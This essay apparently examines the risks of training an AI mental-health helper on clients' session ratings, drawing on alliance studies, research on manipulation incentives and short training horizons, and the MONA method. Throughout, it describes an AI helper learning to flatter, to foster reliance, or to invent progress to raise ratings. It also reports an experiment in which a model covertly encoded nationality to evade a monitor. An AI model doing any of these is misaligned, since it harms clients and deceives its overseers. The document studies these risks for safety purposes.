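In the 2020 analysis, alliance predicted later symptoms more strongly in clients who had better alliances and milder symptoms overall. Ratings may therefore be least informative for clients who are doing badly and don't get on with the therapist, and these are the clients a helper most needs to adapt to.

In *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, Maaß, Witthöft and colleagues (2025) followed 114 clients with depression to see whether clients' behavior in sessions was linked to how they rated those sessions. When a client was more open, interested and friendly than usual in one session, the therapist tended to rate the alliance higher in later sessions, but the client did not. The therapists may have let a good impression of the client affect their view of the relationship.

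The data came from a trial in which trained raters regularly gave some therapists ratings of their competence. Those therapists' competence scores improved, but their clients did not become less depressed than the other therapists' clients or rate the alliance higher. In this case, the clients' ratings were a better guide to the outcome than the trained raters' were, which supports learning from clients.

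### High scores

Clients tend to give high ratings. In the Dutch clinic, the average SRS score was between 33 and 34 out of 40, which is still below the form's cutoff of 36. With an average of 33.7 and a standard deviation of 5.3, a perfect score is only 1.2 standard deviations above it.

This limits how much a helper can gain. Suppose the correlation of .278 applies to the SRS and is entirely causal. If training led every client to give every session 40 out of 40, the predicted benefit would be 1.2 × 0.28, or about a third of a standard deviation. The reward couldn't reflect any improvement beyond that. Well before that point, it would also be a poor way to distinguish a decent session from an excellent one, since Nora might give both 38.

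Clients may give high scores out of politeness. The Dutch study by Kamp and colleagues has some evidence on this. Therapists did not see the scores in the first two phases, and in the third they discussed them with the client. The average scores in the three phases were 33.7, 33.2 and 34.2. If clients had mainly been sparing the therapist's feelings, and knew that the therapist wouldn't see the form, we would expect much lower scores in the first two phases.

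The increase in the third phase was statistically significant, so politeness may have raised the scores a little. But the discussions might also have improved the relationship. The third phase also had scores from only 62 clients, compared with 119 in the first, and those 62 may have been the more contented ones. Scores would probably still be high without politeness, for example if Nora were rating a machine.

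### Useful sessions with low ratings

Therapists call a strain or break in the working relationship a rupture, and getting past it a repair. Suppose the therapist suggests a longer train ride before Nora is ready. She feels pushed, says so, and rates the session 31. When they talk about it the next week, they find that her family also pushes her, and that she usually gives in and then cancels. They agree on a shorter ride, and this time she goes. The session she rated 31 was probably one of the most useful.

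Maaß and colleagues describe a study by Huber and others of 386 clients receiving psychodynamic therapy. Every five sessions, the clients rated the alliance and how far they were taking responsibility and acting on their own ideas. During the first 20 sessions, clients who became more active in this way went on to rate the alliance lower, although their symptoms improved afterwards.

A good alliance at the start predicted that clients would become more active later, so Huber and others concluded that clients need a solid relationship before they can take charge. The study relied on clients' own reports at long intervals, so it can't show what happened in any single session. Still, it suggests that a helper rewarded for each alliance score separately would earn the most reward by keeping clients comfortable and a little passive.

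If ruptures can be useful, alliances that improve during treatment should go with good outcomes. *Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Family-Involved Treatment for Youth Problems* found a correlation of .281 between improvement in the alliance and outcome, but only three samples had measured improvement, and the confidence interval included zero. Claus, Raulfs and colleagues (2026) may provide better data. In *Sudden gains and early response in routine outpatient psychotherapy*, they plan to follow 300 clients for up to 27 sessions and have them regularly report on symptoms, daily functioning, the alliance, and ruptures and repairs.

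### Changing standards

Nora may also change what she means by a mark. In her first session she gives 9.5 for feeling understood, because nobody has taken the panic seriously before. Ten sessions later she is used to being taken seriously and expects the therapist to remember what she said about her sister, so she gives a better session 8.8. Flückiger and colleagues raise this problem in their 2018 meta-analysis. A client who agrees early on that her therapist appreciates her may mean something different by the same answer later, when they are discussing painful subjects.

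With a human therapist, shifts like this are mostly noise, but an AI helper in training could also cause them. If it often tells Nora that most people with panic never get back on a train, she may lower her standards and give higher ratings to sessions that would have disappointed her in week one.

### Clients who leave no rating

If seven of ten clients rate their sessions 37 and the other three rate theirs 25, the average is 33.4. If the three unhappy clients quit, the average rises to 37, though nobody is better off.

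Ratings are often missing on mental health apps. In a 2026 study of Yuna, an app with an AI coach that employers offer to their staff, 75.3% of sessions had no end-of-session rating (McAlister, Jewell and colleagues, *Immediate and Sustained Improvements in Mood and Stress Associated With Yuna*). Users who gave these ratings had 6.66 sessions on average, compared with 1.85 for those who did not, so the ratings come mostly from people who liked the app enough to return.

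A helper trained on session ratings gets no reward or penalty for a session the client doesn't rate. If Nora finds a session useless, closes the app and never opens it again, that session doesn't count against the helper. Developers could treat a missing rating as a low one, but the helper would then get more reward for keeping people in conversation until they filled in the form, and for bringing back clients who no longer need help.

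### When a rating can stand in for recovery

Statisticians call an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. Doctors might use a tumor's size after two months as a surrogate for survival, for example. A correlation with the later outcome is not enough. The usual condition is that, once we know the early measurement, knowing which treatment the person had tells us nothing more about the outcome:

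P(outcome | rating, treatment) = P(outcome | rating)

For Nora, this means that a rating of 38 must correspond to the same chance of recovery whichever helper she gives it to. If it does, and if higher ratings go with better results, then any helper that gets better ratings also gets better results.

Flattery breaks this condition. Suppose one helper works steadily on its clients' fear of trains, while another tells its clients that they are brave and that anyone would avoid trains after what they have been through. Each helper has 100 clients, and the figures are invented.

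| | Steady helper | Flattering helper |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who give high ratings | 50 | 90 |
| Of these, recovered at six months | 30 (60%) | 27 (30%) |
| Clients who give lower ratings | 50 | 10 |
| Of these, recovered at six months | 20 (40%) | 2 (20%) |
| Recovered in total | 50 | 29 |

For both helpers, clients who give high ratings recover more often than clients who give lower ones, so a study of either helper would find the usual positive correlation. But if we applied the steady helper's recovery rates to the flattering helper, we would predict 58 recoveries instead of the actual 29. Training on ratings would select the flattering helper.

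A rupture can instead make ratings understate benefit. A helper that asks clients to do difficult things may get lower ratings than its results deserve, and training on those ratings would then discourage it from asking.

Human therapists flatter clients too, but those in the alliance studies were trying to treat their clients and had training, supervisors and a conscience. Warmth and competent work probably went together in most of their sessions. A model trained only on the rating could learn warmth without competence if warmth is easier to produce. We can't use the figure of .278 to estimate how much models would learn to flatter, because it comes from therapists who weren't under the same pressure to raise their ratings.

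To test the condition, researchers would have to assign clients to different helpers at random, collect session ratings, and measure outcomes months later. They could then check whether the choice of helper still predicted the outcome among clients who gave the same ratings. The result would hold only for the helpers tested, so further training on ratings could make it out of date. Researchers would also have to decide which outcome matters because, as Claus and colleagues point out, milder symptoms don't always come with better daily functioning.

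### Do the questions mean the same thing with an AI?

Some alliance questionnaires ask clients about the therapist's attitude, with items such as "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare." Nora could be right or wrong about a human therapist, but it is less clear what would make the statement true of an AI helper, so her answer may mainly measure how well the helper expresses concern. The SRS avoids part of this problem by asking whether she felt heard, understood and respected, which she can answer whether the helper is a person or an AI. But a helper can also get a high rating on a question about feelings more easily through words alone.

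Evidence from before today's chatbots is mixed. The 2018 meta-analysis found a correlation of .275 in 23 samples of internet-based therapy, nearly the same as for in-person therapy. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* found less consistent results across individual studies. In one study, clients' ratings at six weeks predicted outcomes in face-to-face therapy but not in a combined treatment. In another, ratings predicted outcomes in a treatment that blended therapy with technology, but not in face-to-face therapy.

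*Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (2025) provides the most direct evidence about a current AI helper. Hull, Zhang and colleagues followed users of Ash, a chatbot trained on transcripts of care and clinicians' annotations. The users reported symptoms every two weeks and answered 12 questions about their alliance with Ash, such as whether it understood what they were trying to accomplish. Their alliance ratings averaged 3.96 out of 5, similar to ratings of human therapists. Higher ratings at week two predicted larger improvements at week six, accounting for 9% of the differences in depression and 11% in anxiety. These percentages correspond to correlations of about .30 and .33, close to the figure for human therapy.

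Clients' ratings of an AI can contain about as much information as their ratings of a person. But Hull and colleagues describe no training on these ratings, so Ash, like the human therapists, was not under pressure to raise them. The direction of causation is also uncertain. The users who improved fastest had already fallen below the clinical threshold when they rated the alliance in week two, so they may have rated Ash highly because they felt better.

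The ratings were much less useful for telling individuals apart. Hull and colleagues grouped users by how they changed over time. The 48.2% who hardly improved rated their alliance with Ash at an average of 42.4 out of 60 at week two, compared with 45.6 for the 42.3% who improved gradually. Individual ratings varied so much that a randomly chosen gradual improver would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen user who hardly improved only about 58% of the time. The 29 rapid improvers stood out more clearly, with an average of 53.0.

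Answers to the 12 questions also correlated unusually strongly with one another. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, was .96 for Ash, while the main alliance questionnaires in human therapy typically score between .81 and .87. Hull and colleagues take the high value as a sign that the questionnaire works well. It could also mean that people answered all 12 questions from one general impression of Ash, in which case separate scores for goals, methods and the bond would add little. But alpha can differ between versions of a questionnaire for other reasons.

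Average depression scores in the cohort fell from 15.5 to 10.8 out of 27 over six weeks, but there was no control group. The researchers reviewed 1,808 records and included 305 users in the analysis. All of them had at least moderate symptoms at the start, and people who start with symptoms that severe often improve without help. The analysis also left out users who quit straight away, because it required at least one later questionnaire. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

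Commercial apps usually ask simpler questions. The Mental app, which sells mainly to men, asks users to rate each conversation with its AI on a five-star scale. McAlister, Jewell and Huberty analyzed 59,602 sessions in *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2026). Users had rated 58.3% of them, giving an average of 4.5 stars. Users also labeled some sessions, choosing "Felt seen" for 40.1% of those and "Misunderstood me" for 4.8%. The researchers' employer is paid to act as the app's science team, and the study didn't measure whether users got better.

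Each additional star was associated with 35% higher odds that the user would return. But users came back after about 88% of sessions they rated one star, compared with 92.6% of all sessions. Heavy users push up both figures, since 30.6% of users had only one session. McAlister and colleagues suggest that people return because they need help and have few alternatives, and warn that frequent use may sometimes indicate overreliance. A client's return is therefore weak evidence that the last session was good.

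Besides satisfaction, the Yuna study measured mood, which users reported with a slider before and after each session. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the average fell from 0.54 before a session to 0.45 after, an effect size of 0.55. If that improvement lasted, users should have started their next session in a better mood, but starting mood improved by only about 0.0002 per session. At that rate, it would take about 450 sessions to improve as much as mood did within a single session.

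The comparison is somewhat unfair to Yuna. People may open the app mainly when they feel bad, which would hide improvement in the rest of their week. Neither figure had a control group. But if developers rewarded a helper for the change in a client's mood from the start of a session to its end, the helper could earn nearly the same reward every week from a client whose life stayed the same.

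## What a one-session horizon prevents and what it permits

Even if Nora's ratings were as informative as ratings could be, the incentive claim would still need a separate defense, because it is about what training rewards. Would a helper trained on one session at a time gain anything by changing her?

### A client whose standards can change

In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, one fixed function scores everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions. At each step there is a state of the world, s, and a state of the person, θ (theta), which includes anything that affects how the person judges, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action, a, which can change both the world and the person. The reward is

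Rθ(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the state of the world afterwards. The θ lets the model represent Nora's changing standards. She might give the same session 30 out of 40 in week one and 38 in week ten, and nothing in the model makes either mark the correct one.

If the person rates each step according to her preferences at that step, training maximizes the expected sum of those ratings, Rθ₁ + Rθ₂ + …, over H steps. The system can raise this sum by doing things she likes or by changing her into someone who gives higher ratings.

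The main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and he changes back if it then leaves him alone.

| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he started | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Leaving him alone throughout gives a reward of 10 per step. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout gives a reward of -100 at the first step and 100 at each later one.

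| Horizon | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |

So a system makes Bob a conspiracy theorist if its horizon is three or more steps, but not if it is one or two.

### Three effects of a shorter horizon

Some researchers had recommended short horizons to avoid giving a system an incentive to influence people, while others had examples in which a system with a one-step horizon still gained by doing so. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects.

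A shorter horizon keeps the helper from learning some kinds of influence in training. Suppose the helper could turn Nora against her sister's advice, but only by raising small doubts in four sessions in a row. If every training conversation lasts one session, the helper never reaches the fourth doubt, so training can't reward the plan for working.

This protection is weaker for a helper that learns from real clients over months. Nora's sessions continue whether or not training adds their ratings together, so the helper could still raise doubts in four sessions in a row if each doubt improved that session's rating.

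A shorter horizon also removes the incentive for slow influence. Bob's first encounter with conspiracy theories lowers the reward by 100 points, and a system that counts only one or two steps never recovers them. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with no randomness, two ways of judging and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a long enough horizon will always make the change worthwhile, because the loss happens once and the gain recurs at every step.

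Another of their examples is closer to what might happen with a rating form. A person can be a strict or a generous judge. When strict, she rates the system 5 if it leaves her alone and 0 if it tries to influence her, and when generous she rates it 25 and 20. She would rather be left alone in either case. But if she starts out strict, a system with a two-step horizon earns 0 + 25 by making her generous and then stopping, compared with 5 + 5 for leaving her alone throughout. With a one-step horizon, the system does better by leaving her alone. The middle proposal is meant to prevent this kind of manipulation, in which the helper spends one session lowering Nora's standards and collects higher ratings in later sessions.

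The third effect works in the other direction, because training with a shorter horizon ignores delayed costs. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender that can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward immediately, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. The system chooses clickbait when its horizon is one step and news when the horizon is longer.

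Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested a longer horizon as a remedy for clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could also favor strategies that take time to set up, such as getting users addicted. The addiction example is hypothetical, and they say it is still unclear whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

### Four ways to spend a session

All three effects matter for Nora. Suppose the helper has four options for her next session:

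- Ordinary support: it listens and goes over the week with her.
- Flattery: it praises her courage and excuses her from taking trains. She loves the session, but she likes each later one a little less because nothing changes.
- Fostering reliance: it advises her not to try anything difficult without talking to it first. This annoys her slightly today, but she comes to feel that she can't manage without the sessions and rates them more highly.
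- Planned exposure: they plan a one-stop train ride. She finds the session hard, then rates later ones more highly as she starts to travel.

The numbers below are invented. They give the change in Nora's ratings compared with ordinary support, over this session and the next five.

| | This session | Each later session | Total, 1 session | Total, 3 sessions | Total, 6 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
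| Ordinary support | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattery | +3 | −1 | **+3** | **+1** | −2 |
| Fostering reliance | −1 | +1 | −1 | **+1** | **+4** |
| Planned exposure | −2 | +1 | −2 | 0 | +3 |

With a horizon of one session, flattery scores highest, at +3. Over six sessions, its delayed harms bring it down to −2, and fostering reliance scores highest, at +4. Exposure, the treatment, scores +3 over six sessions. It is one point behind reliance at every horizon, so changing the horizon never makes the helper choose it.

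Reliance is probably the most worrying of the four, because Nora would become less able to cope without the helper and would give it better ratings for that. Training one session at a time removes the helper's reason to foster reliance, but also its reason to plan the train ride, since both lose points now and earn them back later.

The long-horizon result depends on small differences. If exposure raised each later rating by 1.5 points instead of 1, it would total 5.5 over six sessions and score highest at any horizon of four sessions or more. Nobody could reliably detect a half-point difference on a 40-point form from one client's ratings. At a horizon of one, exposure would score highest only if Nora rated today's session more than five points higher than in the table.

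Some clients might give a high rating on the day to a helper that explained exposure well, since the SRS asks whether the session dealt with what mattered to them. Training on one session at a time would then favor exposure. The proposal has trouble when useful work is unpleasant at first and a pleasant alternative is available.

A fixed end point causes a further problem. Suppose training adds up the ratings over exactly six sessions, the helper chooses again at each one, and the effects add together. Fostering reliance then adds the most to the total in the first three sessions and ties with flattery in the fourth. In the last two, flattery adds the most, because most or all of the drop in ratings it causes would come after the sixth session. The clickbait example has the same problem, since clickbait is always the best choice at the final step. A horizon that moves forward with each session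 avoids this, because it always includes five more sessions.

### Good influence with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues give a second version of Bob's example that makes the difficulty with exposure clearer. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. If the trainer nudges her anyway, she becomes energized and now rates being left alone −100 and a nudge 100.

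These are exactly Bob's numbers, so a rule that uses only the rewards can't treat the two cases differently. The system leaves both Bob and Diana alone with a horizon of one or two steps and pushes both with a longer one. Many people would want the system to protect Bob but might be glad if it nudged Diana, though Carroll and colleagues point out that nudging her could also be paternalistic.

A therapist would say that exposure leaves Nora able to do more without help, while reliance leaves her able to do less. Her ratings might be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other information.

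A short horizon also doesn't undo bad influence that has already happened. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, he rates getting more conspiracy theories at 100 and being left alone at −100, so a system that looks one step ahead will keep supplying them. Similarly, if Nora arrives with a firm habit of seeking reassurance, a myopic helper would reassure her for as long as she rated it highly.

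Carroll and colleagues suggest a cautious test, under which influence is good only if every version of the person prefers having the system to not having it. Planned exposure might pass, if even the frightened Nora of week one would rather have difficult help than none. Nudging Diana fails, because the tired Diana objects. In many cases, doing nothing is the only option that passes.

### Whether the training is really myopic

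The model's myopic objective maximizes the expected value of Rθ(s, a, s′) at each step, where θ is the person's state before the action changes it. But Nora fills in the SRS at the end of the session, so her rating reflects the standards she has by then.

In Bob's example, if he gives his mark after the system has acted on him, showing him conspiracy theories earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 10, so manipulation earns more even with a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues make this point about training that maximizes the person's final judgment, and they think standard chatbot training on human preferences resembles it. People compare replies after reading them, so a reply can earn reward by persuading them that it is good.

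A single session probably won't make Nora give up on trains for good, but changing her opinion of the session is much easier. The helper could spend the last five minutes before the feedback form listing her progress, including some it has made up.

Training can also have a longer horizon than it seems to. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system picked the best option one step at a time, but the watching time also depended on later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the results, it will tend toward the policy that reinforcement learning would find over the whole session. The proof assumes accurate predictions and a stable environment, which real platforms don't have.

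They conclude that a system's effective horizon is the longest horizon of any measure it optimizes. For Nora's helper, that would be one session, as intended. But suppose the developers decide that a session is good if the client rates it highly and returns within a month. The horizon is now a month, even if nothing else about the training has changed.

Developers can also lengthen the horizon by choosing between finished models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes whether an incentive is present from whether a learner would discover it. If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender would perform better by driving the difficult ones away. A myopic algorithm does not account for how its actions affect who its users are, so it may never discover this incentive, even though the incentive is present.

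A helper has a similar incentive to lose its dissatisfied clients, because their departure raises its average rating. Training on one session at a time hides that incentive. But if developers run ten versions for six months and keep the one with the highest average rating, they might pick the version that lost the most dissatisfied clients.

### Adding a forecast to the reward

Training could keep the short horizon and still encourage exposure if someone rewarded the helper in advance for work likely to help the client later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this kind of reward in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They designed the method at Google DeepMind for future AI systems whose strategies people might not understand well enough to judge.

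They start from three objectives. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action with the highest

r + (expected later rewards)

Myopic training drops the second term and chooses the action with the highest r. MONA instead chooses the action with the highest

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the consequences, because approval that depends on outcomes can bring back the incentives of a longer horizon.

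The result depends heavily on what the overseer forecasts. Suppose a therapist correctly predicts how each of Nora's four options would change her next five ratings. The approvals are then 0 for support, −5 for flattery, +5 for reliance and +5 for exposure. Adding today's ratings gives the same six-session totals as before, and reliance has the highest, at +4.

Now suppose the therapist forecasts how much each option will help Nora, and gives support 0, flattery −4, reliance −4 and exposure +6. Adding today's ratings brings the totals to 0, −1, −5 and +4, so exposure scores highest. The helper plans the train ride because the therapist, who understands panic, expects it to help. A client could also make such a forecast, but Nora would approve of exposure in week one only if she already believed in it.

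In theory, this can do better than copying therapists. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately forecasts the rewards that would follow each action if an expert then took over, the trained system earns at least as much reward as the expert. They describe this as a one-step improvement on the expert, compared with no improvement for imitation. But the proof covers only the measured reward, so if that reward is Nora's rating, a system could be rated as highly as a therapist while getting worse results.

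### What the theorem covers

The safety argument for MONA uses a diagram of causes and effects, in which each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that quantity, to something the agent is rewarded for. This means the agent could do better if it could set that quantity directly.

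With ordinary reinforcement learning, what the helper does in session 3 affects Nora's state, which affects her state in session 4, and so on to session 9 and its rating. The ratings from all these sessions count as reward for session 3, so the helper has a control incentive over Nora's state at every later session. With MONA, the only rewards for session 3 are its own rating and its approval, and Nora's state in session 4 affects neither. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has control incentives over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but over no later states or rewards.

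The helper therefore has no reason to use session 3 to lower Nora's standards for session 9, but it does have a reason to influence whoever gives the approval. If that is Nora, the helper could win her approval by promising that one more week of breathing exercises will have her on a train by Christmas.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't stop a system from earning an undeserved reward in a single step. Their example is sycophancy, in which a chatbot chooses the reply that agrees with the user over the true one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) says more generally that a system with a short horizon can still stumble on a trick that earns an immediate reward. Flattery in Nora's table is an example of such a trick.

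The length of a step also matters. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it can take into account, so every reply to Nora is a step. If training credits all the replies in a session with the rating at the end, the theorem covers only what happens between sessions. The helper could still learn to make Nora doubt her own judgment in the first ten minutes and benefit from that doubt in the last ten.

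Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough that they can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. In a therapy conversation, that might mean approving or rejecting each reply, which Nora can't do without ruining the conversation.

The theorem also uses a narrower definition of incentive than Carroll and colleagues do. A control incentive exists only where changing something helps to earn the reward. Carroll and colleagues count an influence incentive whenever every best policy changes how the person's standards develop, even as a side effect. If the helper flatters Nora every week because flattery earns reward every week, her standards may drift over the months. By the theorem, the helper has no control incentive over that drift, but it does have an influence incentive under the broader definition, because flattering her is the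 best policy and changes how her standards develop.

Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because accidental influence isn't always milder than influence a system gains from. If Nora ends up content to stay at home, she may care little whether the system gained from influencing her.

Farquhar and colleagues also point out that a shorter horizon gives no strict guarantee. In a small example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the path with the highest total reward, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. Similarly, a myopic agent could take the first step of a harmful plan by chance, because that step brings immediate reward. They think this is much less dangerous than searching for such plans. They also expect MONA to make systems less capable in some tasks, and in 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

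### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

Farquhar and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that myopic training is much harder than ordinary training and not clearly safer. Rohin Shah, who was later senior author on the MONA paper, wrote a long reply.

Ngo objects that myopic training is difficult because the supervisor must predict what each action will lead to. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the supervisor can wait for the reply and reward the agent if it is a good one. The training algorithm then assigns credit to the earlier actions that led to the reward. In myopic training, the supervisor has to decide whether the email was a good idea before the reply arrives.

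Shah replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, because we can't wait a hundred years to reward an action. Until we can trust the agent to choose what we would call good, he would rather have a person make those predictions, perhaps with the agent's help. He added that a supervisor could watch events unfold and then approve or disapprove of each earlier action.

Ngo answered that this would bring the problem back. If a series of actions fools the supervisor into thinking the result is wonderful, she will approve of every action in the series. Shah agreed that a supervisor who worries about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't wait that long before judging.

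Shah's first reply is weaker in Nora's case because the relevant wait is six months rather than a century. Ngo's objection is stronger because therapists are poor at the forecasts they would have to make. In the study by Hannan that Lambert describes, therapists missed almost every client who got worse. The statistical method did much better, but it predicted decline from the clients' scores, which is easier than predicting whether a particular reply will help.

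Ngo also argued that training with a short horizon doesn't produce an agent that thinks only about the short term. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, we can define an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

where γ sets how much later rewards count and the maximum is over the next possible actions, a′. An agent trained on R with a long horizon has the same best behavior as one trained myopically on M. So if a supervisor approves of actions because they will lead to good results in five years, the agent does well by planning five years ahead.

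Shah agreed and said the benefit he had in mind was protection against mistakes in the reward, not short-term thinking. When an agent maximizes its total reward over a long period, a small mistake in the reward can make a disastrous plan score highest. He thought small mistakes in approval were unlikely to do this, because the supervisor would have to approve of the actions that made up the plan. One of his examples was a game in which a boat earned points by going around in circles instead of finishing the race. Someone judging each move would not have approved of the circling. Shah granted that a person giving ordinary rewards could also have prevented it, but he thought people are better at approving actions than at assigning rewards.

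Ngo doubted that this would hold for an agent capable enough to be useful, because a supervisor who approves of whatever she expects to work will also approve of gaining power, which usually helps. Shah answered that the supervisor would see an agent trying to take over the world to collect more berries, and would disapprove.

They also disagreed about manipulation. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in enough detail to see why the book would sell, the propaganda may persuade her too. If she predicts it in less detail, she can't reward good plans that depend on those details. In Nora's case, the helper might suggest spending ten sessions on confidence before she goes near a train. A therapist approving the first session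 would have to imagine the other nine, and might find a bad plan as convincing as Nora does.

Shah thought they mainly disagreed about whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences, and Ngo broadly agreed. In Shah's view, people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five others with that person's organs, and he doubted that they add up the consequences first.

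Therapy has many such rules of thumb, and trained raters can score a transcript against them. In the trial behind Maaß and colleagues' data, therapists who received such ratings improved their scores, but their clients did no better. A helper trained on that kind of approval might learn to follow the rules without helping more.

Rules may be more useful for ruling out harmful actions. A therapist doesn't need to forecast Nora's next six months to see that the helper has told her to try nothing difficult on her own. Suppose approval consists only of a 4-point penalty each for flattery and for fostering reliance. With today's ratings added, flattery gets −1, reliance −5, exposure −2 and ordinary support 0. The helper stops flattering Nora and fostering reliance, and gives ordinary support every week. It would plan the train ride only if somebody predicted that the ride was worth more than the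 two points it loses in today's rating.

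## How alliance and progress scores create different incentives

Developers could train the helper on the alliance score that clients give at the end of each session or on the progress score they give at the start of the next. They can use either score to credit individual sessions, but the easiest ways to raise the two scores differ.

### Minutes later and a week later

Nora gives the alliance score a few minutes after the helper's last reply. The score depends mostly on the conversation, so it's a fairly clear signal about the helper, though her sister's visit might affect it a little. For the same reason, the helper can easily raise the score by pleasing her. The last few replies are fresh in her mind, and a compliment can raise the score even if its effect fades soon after she marks the four lines.

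A compliment on Tuesday probably won't change how a client rates her close relationships and work the following Tuesday. To raise the progress score, the helper has to do something whose effect lasts a week, which rules out a lot of flattery.

But the progress score can rise without Nora recovering. She is calmest in the weeks when she avoids trains. If the helper suggests taxis, next week's score will probably go up. If it plans a one-stop ride, she may spend the week dreading it. The progress score can therefore reward avoidance, just as the alliance score can reward flattery. Like the symptom score at six months, it measures outcome, but it is available much sooner. Duncan and Reese expect clients who benefit to show it within three to six sessions, so a reward based only on the next week's score may miss that benefit.

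The progress score is also noisy. The threshold for reliable change, 6 points, implies that measurement error alone gives the difference between two scores a standard deviation of about 3 points. If one way of running a session raised the next score by one point more than another, the usual formula for comparing two averages shows that developers would need about 150 sessions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if nothing else in clients' lives affected their scores. Nora will never have that many sessions. Training on many clients' pooled sessions could detect the difference, but the AI helper would then learn what suits clients on average rather than what suits Nora.

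The progress score Nora gives at the start of session 4, before the helper has said anything, reflects the result of session 3. Software that stores the two forms from each session together could easily credit that score to session 4. If she never comes back after session 3, that session has an alliance score but no progress score.

Waiting a week also weakens the safety argument for short horizons. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained with MONA, which combines immediate reward with an overseer's forecast, has no control incentive over later states. If next week's progress score is the reward for session 3, the helper has a control incentive over Nora's state at the start of session 4. It can gain from anything in session 3 that changes how she spends the week or how she judges it afterwards.

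### From forecast to outcome

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the overseer's approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Methods lower on the list base approval more on what the action actually leads to. The right-hand column applies each method to a reply in Nora's first session.

| Basis for approving an action | Nora's case |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | A therapist considers whether she could get Nora traveling from here |
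| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | A therapist predicts how much the reply will help, with the helper continuing |
| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | A panel of experts or a statistical model predicts it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The therapist treats a simulated Nora |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The helper treats a simulated Nora |
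| The agent finishes the task in the real world | The helper treats Nora, and developers look at her final score |

The first option is very restrictive because the agent earns approval only for plans the overseer could complete. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. The third can go wrong if the predictor forecasts the measured reward instead of what the overseer cares about. The therapist who forecast Nora's ratings, and so approved of fostering reliance, made this mistake. The last option is ordinary reinforcement learning.

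The alliance score is closest to the second option, with Nora as the overseer. When she marks whether the helper's approach suits her, she hasn't yet seen what the session will do for her, so she is partly guessing whether it will work. A therapist reading the transcript would make that guess from outside the conversation, but Nora makes it just after the helper has talked to her for half an hour. The progress score belongs with the last option because it measures a real outcome, although only over one week.

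Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. A language model processed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model could therefore get a higher reward by conveying nationality in the rewritten text without the monitor detecting it, then using it to decide on the loan.

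The model learned to do this when training credited the first step with the reward from the second. It didn't when training credited each step separately and another language model judged the rewriting. The researchers then kept the separate credit but had a frozen model, one that was no longer learning, read the rewritten application and make the decision. They used the quality of that decision as the approval for the rewriting. The gaming returned, which the researchers confirmed by changing only the nationality on the applications and finding that this affected the decisions.

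The model in training got no credit for its own later decisions, but it could still earn approval by influencing what the frozen model did next. In Nora's case, she acts next. The helper is rewarded for whatever it sets up in session 3 if she does it during the week and feels better for it, whether that is taking a train ride or canceling a trip. The loan experiment had only two steps and a strong built-in temptation, so it shows that outcome-based approval can undo the protection, but not how often this would happen with clients.

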